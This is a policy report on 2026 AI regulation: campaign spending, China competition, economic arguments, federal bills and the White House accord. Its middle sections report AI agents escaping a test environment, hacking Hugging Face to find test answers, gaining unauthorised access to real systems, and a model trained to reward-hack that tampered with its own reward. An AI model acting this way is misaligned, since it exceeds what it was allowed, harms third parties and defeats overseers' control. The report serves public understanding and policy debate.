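| Policy | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic funds a related nonprofit |
| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

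Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety bill, ran in a New York Democratic primary in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal campaign records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost, even though the network supporting him spent almost twice as much as the one opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters wanted regulation.

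This race fits poorly with the simple version of Olson's theory, which predicts that developers will outspend supporters of regulation, because here the supporters were a developer's executives and allies. The records show that, at least in elections, some of the money is on the side of regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

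Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

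### What the records cannot show

Campaign filings list the committee, the amount, the date and the candidate supported or opposed. They often identify the donors, but money can pass through a company first. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

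Anthropic's donations are also hard to trace to a particular use. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, and that the group gave $3 million to a committee supporting Bores. According to Sledge, Anthropic donated on the condition that its money not be spent on elections. The reports could both be accurate if the $3 million came from other donors. Even then, a gift that covers a group's other expenses frees more of its remaining money for elections.

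None of these records shows that a legislator changed a vote. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a match between donations and votes is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how the same members voted before and after a committee spent money on their race. Few AI bills have reached the votes needed for this comparison.

Political money can also influence Congress without leaving a record. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and copied the strategy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that threatened to punish unfriendly candidates. If a member of Congress drops a bill because she fears a campaign against her, the group has influenced her without spending anything. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, thinks companies' money shapes the whole system. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the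 hand that feeds it", he wrote, as Newsweek reported. His view would explain why so few bills advance, but competing priorities and a shortage of experts in Congress would explain it too.

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, estimated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. The figures are based on what organisations report to a public register, and they cover lobbying on all digital laws, not just the AI Act. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the European Commission to delay the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission proposed a delay that November. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but the technical standards were also late, which gave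 the Commission a separate reason to propose a delay.

### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of a pause argue that rules would slow American companies, Chinese companies would catch up, and dangerous agents would still appear, but in a country with worse safeguards. If each step is correct, American rules would weaken the United States without making the world safer.

Whether a rule slows American companies depends on what it requires. Requiring companies to keep logs would take some engineering time, while banning long-term planning agents would stop part of the industry's research. A month of government testing before each release would delay every model by a month, but the delays would not add up, because developers could work on the next model while the government tested the last. Some rules might even help sales, since unreliable agents have put off customers.

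The second step depends on the size of the American lead. Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, are gaining ground, according to the Reuters report *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found a gap about twice as large for cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes unreleased models.

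Suppose American companies lead by *L* months, a rule slows their progress by a fraction *s*, and Chinese companies continue at full speed. Then:

months until Chinese companies catch up = L / s

| Effect of the rule on American progress | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% slower | 60 months | 140 months |
| 25% slower | 12 months | 28 months |
| Complete halt | 3 months | 7 months |

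Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, which would use up the US lead within months. It is a weak argument against rules that would slow developers by a few per cent, and a legislature could revise such rules long before the lead ran out.

The formula probably exaggerates how fast the lead would disappear. Chinese developers rely partly on American chips, and they can train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Amodei wants governments to exploit this dependence. According to Newsweek, he favours limiting chip exports, cracking down on distillation and tightening security at AI companies, so that China slows enough for democracies to "pace the frontier" under strong regulation.

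The last step depends on Chinese companies building such agents with worse safeguards. Since August 2023, China has required companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering it to the public. But these rules mainly concern content that the government considers harmful, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle an agent that resisted shutdown. A Chinese framework of September 2025 lists loss of control as a risk, but it is voluntary. Independent researchers and journalists also have less freedom in China than in the United States to expose failures.

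How much this difference matters can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the chance that an American company is the first to build an agent capable of escaping, *a* the chance of disaster if it is, and *b* the chance of disaster if a Chinese company is first. Then:

total risk = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose, using invented values, that the United States has a 90% chance of being first (*q*), and that the risk is 10% if it is first (*a*) and 20% if China is (*b*). The total risk is then 11%. A rule that halved the American risk to 5% would lower the total as long as the American chance of being first stayed above 60%. If that chance fell to 50%, the total would rise to 12.5%, and the rule's opponents would be right. But if both countries' agents were equally dangerous to begin with, the rule could not raise the total.

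People who disagree about regulation often disagree about *a* and *b*. If Cohen is right about the most capable long-term planning agents, it would matter little which country built one. The builder matters far more for misuse, because a government that controls the best hacking agents can use them against its rivals, and a lead of even a few months might be valuable. Someone who worries mainly about misuse therefore has better reason to put speed first than someone who worries mainly about loss of control.

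Under a verified agreement, neither country would have to slow down alone. Amodei would accept a pause if it were verifiable, "truly global" and included China, though he thinks this unlikely. Inspectors could look for the largest data centres, which need enormous amounts of power, and count the chips that go into them. Checking what the computers are doing is much harder. An inspection system can be imperfect as long as it catches a cheating country before that country gains a decisive lead. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a country that cheated for three months would have agents with horizons about 1.8 times as long as those of a country that complied.

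In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no inspections and required neither country to withdraw a product, so it shows that the two governments can talk about control of AI, but not that they would give up profitable agents.

### The American call for a hands-off approach

In September 2026, the US government hosted ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to Geo News, American officials urged members to avoid new rules for AI, and a White House official said the US would also press them not to create new organisations to oversee AI development. The meeting came six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in. A United Nations panel had recently warned that AI was developing faster than science and policy could follow.

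Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, proposed the "Carolina Principles", which call for governments to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the principles recommend using each sector's existing rules where suitable. All 20 G20 members agreed to the principles, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the principles' other aims as investment in basic research, better routes to market and the adoption of trusted technology.

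The agreement restricts governments less than the American speeches did. Existing consumer law is probably enough when an agent wrongly refuses a refund. An agent that copies itself to computers its operator cannot reach looks like a "novel consideration", so a government could accept the principles and still write rules for such agents. The opposition to new oversight bodies has more serious consequences, because no existing sector regulator is responsible for an agent that escapes from its developer.

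The heads of several AI companies were on the programme, and Reuters noted that American goals largely matched theirs. Officials who accepted the competition argument would have reached the same position without the companies, so the match doesn't prove that the companies shaped the policy. Officials also wanted other countries to keep using American technology, and Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters that the rise of Chinese models had made the administration more anxious about this. Foreign rules that drove American companies away could leave the market to Chinese models that anyone can download.

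### The economic case against early rules

Rules that delay useful agents also have an economic cost. Atkinson told Congress in April how one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year could benefit the American economy. If a rule postponed that growth by a year, output would stay about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of about $300 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion.

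US agencies value preventing a death at $10 million, so one year's loss of that size equals about 30,000 lives. To justify it, a rule would have to cut the chance of a disaster that killed ten million people by 0.3 percentage points, or by six percentage points if the loss continued for 20 years. Many of the security practitioners in the IST survey thought the risk was large enough for such a cut to be possible, but no one can measure how much a particular rule would reduce the risk. The calculation also favours opponents of regulation, because it assumes that a rule for the most capable agents would delay every benefit of AI.

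Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. If audits cost every developer $5 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.01% of its revenue on them, while a start-up that earned $20 million would spend a quarter. European privacy law gives some evidence of this effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers just after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. Use of these suppliers fell by 15%, but sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

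The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics now make this charge, known as regulatory capture, against AI companies whose leaders call for rules. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the term is too mild, because large companies bring about the rules themselves and have no need to capture them later. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

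Companies' behaviour doesn't show whether they support regulation to hold back rivals. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A company would take that position if it wanted to hold back its rivals, but also if it sincerely feared the technology and expected less careful rivals to overtake it. Leading the Future's donors fit the theory poorly, since the president of one of the largest developers is paying to keep regulation light. But they too might gain from some rules, such as a weak federal law that replaced stricter state ones.

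The details of a proposal are better evidence of regulatory capture than the names of its supporters. A compute threshold or an exemption for small developers would place most of the cost on the largest companies. Requiring every developer to hold a licence, under standards drafted by the leading companies, would shift more of the cost to smaller developers. Legislators who fear capture therefore have a reason to pay independent experts to write and check the standards. This matters most if the largest developers get privileged access to the drafters, as critics of the European code of practice allege.

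## What Washington did after the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Congress quickly learned about agents. By the end of September, members of both parties had proposed bills to test agents, log their actions or shut them down, and a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on the technology. But none of these bills had become law by early December, and the main new commitment was a voluntary one that technology executives signed at the White House. This suggests that lack of awareness was not the main reason Congress had not acted on agents earlier.

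### One bill about shopping

Before the incidents, the only draft federal law written specifically for agents was the AI AGENT Act, which was mostly about shopping. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published it as a discussion draft on 29 June. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls it the first of its kind.

Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft would make online platforms with at least 50 million American customers open their services to agents that customers choose. A shopper on Amazon, for example, could use her own agent instead of Amazon's. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and keep real-time records of what the agent did. The agent would have to follow the user's instructions and could not benefit its provider at the user's expense.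 *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from the senator's office, presented the proposal as a way to open up the market for consumer agents.

These duties are owed mainly to the user. An agent that ticks "defective" on a returns form to save its user eight dollars harms the shop but might not breach any duty to the user. The bill also leaves some of the user's own losses unsettled. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the text does not say who would pay if someone asked for "a good hotel in New York" and got a far more expensive room than she expected. Goodman also objects that supervising agents in this way requires records of what an agent did and why, but developers cannot yet reliably explain an agent's reasons.

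When the news came in July, Congress already had two broader proposals that covered the most advanced models, and so the agents that run on them. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a model-testing bill that named loss of control as a risk. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covers AI literacy and job training. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the draft's duties for frontier models as the most important part for many companies.

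### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR later reported that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

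The known damage was small. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported for *Scientific American* that the agents obtained several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told him that companies had run tests like this for years, but the models were now good enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

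The incident, in which the agents took thousands of actions, also shows how hard it is to supervise a long-horizon agent one step at a time. OpenAI said in a separate post that it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that the company had not already been doing this.

Other organisations then reported incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these cases differed from OpenAI's because Claude already had internet access and did not have to break out to get it. A contractor's test environment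 had been connected by mistake, and the institute had granted access on purpose.

Hugging Face made the first announcement, before it knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI's later disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its investigation. No federal law required AI developers to report failed tests to the government, so if Hugging Face had not noticed or had kept quiet, legislators might not have heard about any of this until much later.

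### Whether the agents went rogue

Headlines described OpenAI's agents as "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the idea to OpenAI, although the company's statement does not contain the word. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the description. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker, adding that the agent had basically cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was accurate if it meant only that the agent went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not claim that the agent had malicious goals of its own, but he disagreed that it had simply followed orders, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

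The two experts disagree more about a word than about the facts, but the choice of word affects policy. If the agents merely did as they were told, the remedy is more careful testing, and Woodward did call OpenAI's conduct "probably slightly reckless". If the agents pursued the task by means that nobody wanted, containing the tests better would solve only part of the problem.

The agents acted outside human direction, which is half of the definition of loss of control, but they did not clearly meet the other half because Hugging Face detected and stopped them. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition of a "control incident" that avoids the argument about motives because it depends only on what an agent did.

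Anthropic blamed both its security and its models. It wrote that Claude had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. To investigate the cause, the company trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave nearly as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

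This experiment supports the first step of Cohen's argument better than most earlier evidence, because it shows that training can produce an agent that seeks reward in ways its designers never wanted. The researchers chose flawed environments on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. But such flaws are fairly common, and in the spring Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for real training because of loopholes, broken tasks and similar problems.

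### The bills

The table lists the main federal proposals, including those that already existed in July. Most of the details come from two 2026 Roll Call articles, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* and *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*.

| Proposal | What it would require, and of whom | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | The Energy Department would test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. | The sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026. |
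| Obernolte–Trahan bill, draft in June 2026 | Large frontier developers would publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk. Federal law would override state laws on AI development for three years. | Introduced in the House |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner), 21 July | Large platforms would admit registered agents, whose providers would owe duties to users. | With the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner), 21 July | The most advanced models would undergo mandatory testing before release. Companies could report incidents voluntarily. | Introduced in the Senate |
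| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran), July | Developers would build an off switch into powerful frontier models. Homeland Security could order a shutdown. | Introduced in the House |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer–Lawler), 3 September | NIST would write security standards for organisations that deploy agents. | Introduced in the House |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft, September | AI companies would owe a duty of care, and the government could block unsafe models. | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
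| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar), September | Nobody could build superintelligent AI, and advanced development would pause. | Introduced |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner–Schatz), 29 September | Frontier developers would meet binding standards, give a new board access to models 45 days before release, and report incidents. | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it the same day. |
| Hawley's liability bill, announced 29 September | AI companies would be liable for reckless design, and users for reckless deployment. | Planned |

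Senator Mark Warner released his package on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, but he must have prepared most of it beforehand. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that he cited the break-in when he presented the agent bill. The prepared text of his speech, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), does not mention the break-in. It does warn that the worst national security failures often come when the government recognises a threat but does not act until after a crisis.

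The AI Kill Switch Act was a more direct response. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it within days of OpenAI's statement. A company that refused a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's revenue was about $110 million a day in the third quarter, so the largest fine would take less than a fifth of it. That is a serious penalty, but a company that expected a model to earn more than the fine might still be tempted to keep it running. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on 16 September, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on it.

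The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder. Sabin reports that compliance with its standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies that bid for federal contracts to meet them. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards, which would cover tamper-proof logs and an up-to-date inventory of an organisation's agents.

At the other extreme, the Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use. Cohen's narrower ban on long-term planning agents would also have covered some harmless systems.

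Several of the bills would have done little to prevent the July break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. One of the models involved was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule giving officials access 45 days before release would not have applied to it. A shutdown order would also have come too late, since Hugging Face had already stopped the agents by the time OpenAI's staff contacted it. The reporting duty in the AI Safety Board bill fits the case better. It would give developers 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Liability for reckless design could also apply wherever an agent was running.

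### A resignation and a wave of warnings

In August, pressure for restraint came mostly from AI companies' employees and from the left. More than 1,100 people who worked at the leading laboratories signed a petition. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in a letter telling the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development. On 10 August, House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the companies' chief executives, in a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026).

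Then the companies asked for rules. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. The company wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements. He also favoured global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

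In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Senators Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bipartisan bill. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), people close to the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the senators' main motive and considered the bill the only realistic chance of passing safety legislation before the elections.

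One researcher's warning apparently influenced Congress more than a break-in by hundreds of agents did. Focusing-event theory predicts the opposite, because Coxon's resignation harmed nobody. Timing may explain this. Congress usually spends August away from Washington, so the July news of the break-in reached members just before they left, while Coxon's warning reached them just after they returned. The break-in may also have made the warning easier to believe. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in September that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm agents could do. But the two senators had already been pressing for the same bill for a year.

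### The case for self-regulation

President Trump and Speaker Johnson opposed new restrictions. Johnson said that technology companies overstated the danger of AI wiping out humanity. He saw no need for a law even if the companies were right to be cautious, because they could act on their own. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", he said on 15 September. He argued that a government moratorium, however, would make the United States lose its lead over China.

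Trump went further in social media posts on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt it. He wrote that China's president had just promised not to obstruct AI, and that AI and data centres would drive more economic growth than oil or the internet. He also thought the government had all the authority it needed: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

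Some Republicans held a milder version of this view. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first. Congress could then write some of them into law and set consequences for companies that broke them. Letting the industry go first has a practical advantage, because the engineers who build agents know more about controlling them than congressional staff do.

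The companies' conduct gives Johnson some support. In April, before any of the public incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month to fix their flaws. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the July incidents, it paused its riskiest tests until it had added new safeguards. No law required these steps. But Anthropic admitted that its earlier work had missed the tests that outside contractors ran, where its July incidents occurred.

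Johnson's argument is weaker when applied to the speed of the whole industry. If OpenAI delayed a model by three months and lost a tenth of that quarter's sales to its rivals, it would lose about $1 billion at its recent revenue. If every competitor delayed too, the loss would be much smaller because customers would have nowhere better to go. Each company could therefore sincerely prefer a general slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. An agreement among the companies to hold back products could also break antitrust law. Anthropic distinguished between one company slowing down and the whole industry doing so, and wrote that pacing across the industry requires coordination with government.

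Trump's claim about existing powers is partly right. General law already covers many of the harms agents cause, and the FTC can investigate companies that mislead the public. But prosecutors would struggle to prove intent under hacking law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with more than a dozen technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by the president and the executives. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out layers of controls and audits. It leaves open whether these steps will later become binding rules.

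Trump told reporters that there should be "tremendous self-regulation". Asked why the public should trust the executives, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He called the commitment "morally binding". Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted that it was unclear who would enforce the commitment.

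The administration already had a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, under Executive Order 14409. In August, five Democratic senators complained that its standards were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Senator Mark Warner's office. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies comply, because the framework is not public. By September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it, LaCasse reports, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for a copy.

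While the executives were at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department, that he would prefer a role for independent judges, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". His complaint about haste was reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, answered the argument for self-regulation by asking whether companies heading for some of the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of their investors.

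### The hearing of 30 September

The next day, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Five experts, including the president of METR and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, answered questions about agents for the whole session. At a House roundtable in April, members had asked mainly about chatbots, deepfakes and electricity. Hawley also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the hearing, but he declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

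Hawley argued that agents are products, so companies that make them recklessly should pay when the agents crash a hospital's systems or shut down a bank. He also wanted to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to anyone who uses an agent to commit a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought state injury law and the FTC's existing powers could address much of the problem, but he urged Congress to add strict liability for developers. Hobbhahn recommended mandatory tests while a company is still developing a model and using it internally, which would cover the circumstances of the July break-in.

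Most of the other Republicans at the hearing drew a different conclusion from what they had learned about agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must not fall behind China. Scott and Ernst, at least, still treated China as the greater danger, even at a hearing devoted to rogue agents. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud and children, but also about incident reporting. Democrats concentrated on mandatory standards.

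### The FTC inquiry

The FTC took the federal action with the most legal force, using powers it already had. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It had begun the inquiry in the summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

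The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated breaking a public promise as deception. It could therefore give the White House accord some legal effect. A company that publicly commits to outside audits and then skips them might be deceiving its customers. But the agency can act only when a company breaks a promise or treats consumers unfairly, so it could not easily require an off switch that no company had promised.

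The inquiry fits Trump's view that existing powers are enough, but it also depends on him more than it once would have. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC less free to pursue companies against his wishes.

### Why no bill passed

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. No single bill had enough support among them. People alarmed by the same incidents could choose between testing, standards, liability, off switches and a ban, and each approach had its own sponsors.

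They also had little time. The House was due to leave for six weeks on about 18 September, roughly ten days after Coxon's resignation. Even the Patriot Act, which nearly everyone in Washington wanted, took Congress 45 days to pass. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards for AI, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, considered the chance to act before the elections "essentially shut". But the lack of time was partly a choice, because the speaker controls the House schedule and he did not want a bill. Senate Republicans were not in a hurry either. At their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm, they did not discuss AI regulation in depth.

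Preemption divided people who might otherwise have agreed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz insisted a federal law had to deal with what he called a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and that the draft he was negotiating would override them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. A ban on state rules would take effect at once, but the strength of a federal standard would depend on enforcement by an administration that opposed new rules.

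The Obernolte–Trahan bill is a compromise. It would override state laws on how companies develop models for only three years, and states could still regulate how people use them. For example, a state could require a shop to keep logs of what the AI agent that handles its returns does, but could not tell the developer how to test the underlying model. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

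The president's opposition raised the number of votes a bill needed. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where the 2024 election gave Republicans 53 of the 100 seats. If all 47 Democrats and their allies supported a bill, they would need 13 Republicans to pass it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes, and therefore 20 Republicans, along with two thirds of the House. Trump never had to veto a bill, because Republican members knew from his public statements that a vote for regulation would put them at odds with him.

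On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled. "I'm frustrated by that", Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the elections. In early December, Newsweek still described AI bills as waiting in committee.

### How much five months can prove

These events suggest that knowing about the danger of agents was not enough to make Congress regulate them in an election year, under a president who opposed new rules. Warner told the Senate that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. He was promoting a bill and may have exaggerated, but the leaders who decide what gets a vote had clearly heard of the danger, and some publicly rejected it.

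The incidents could still have been necessary for Congress to take up the risks of agents. Nearly all the proposals aimed specifically at agents came after the incidents, and the Senate would probably not have held its September hearing without them. Counting bills is also a crude way to measure what members know, because introducing one takes little effort and a member can do it to get into the news. Nobody has published surveys that asked members of Congress the same questions about agents before and after July.

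The incidents may also have been too mild to show how Washington would respond to a disaster. The victim was another AI company, which lost some credentials and data, and no member of the public lost money or got hurt. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky in this respect. Senator Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the elections, which suggests he expected a worse incident to produce a different response.

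Five months is also a short time in which to pass a law. Congress passed its oil pollution law about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though it had older bills to draw on. A law on agents that took as long would pass in December 2027. Because the short calendar, the dispute over state laws and the president's opposition all coincided, nobody can tell from this one case which mattered most, and a bill might have failed even if Trump had said nothing.

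### Plans for the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will decide which bills come to a vote. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu are promoting a House select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is reportedly open to it, but members of the committees that now oversee AI may not want to share their authority. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a similar committee for the Senate, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

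Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. The 1946 committee could draft bills and send them to both chambers, which few joint committees have been able to do. A similar committee could settle disputes among committees that would otherwise each write part of an AI law. Don Beyer, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran are also starting a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or advance a bill, but it can help members agree on one.

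Representative Greg Casar has narrowed his demands. In November he said that banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would still undermine Anthropic's core strategy. In December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and repeated his wider demand for a pause.

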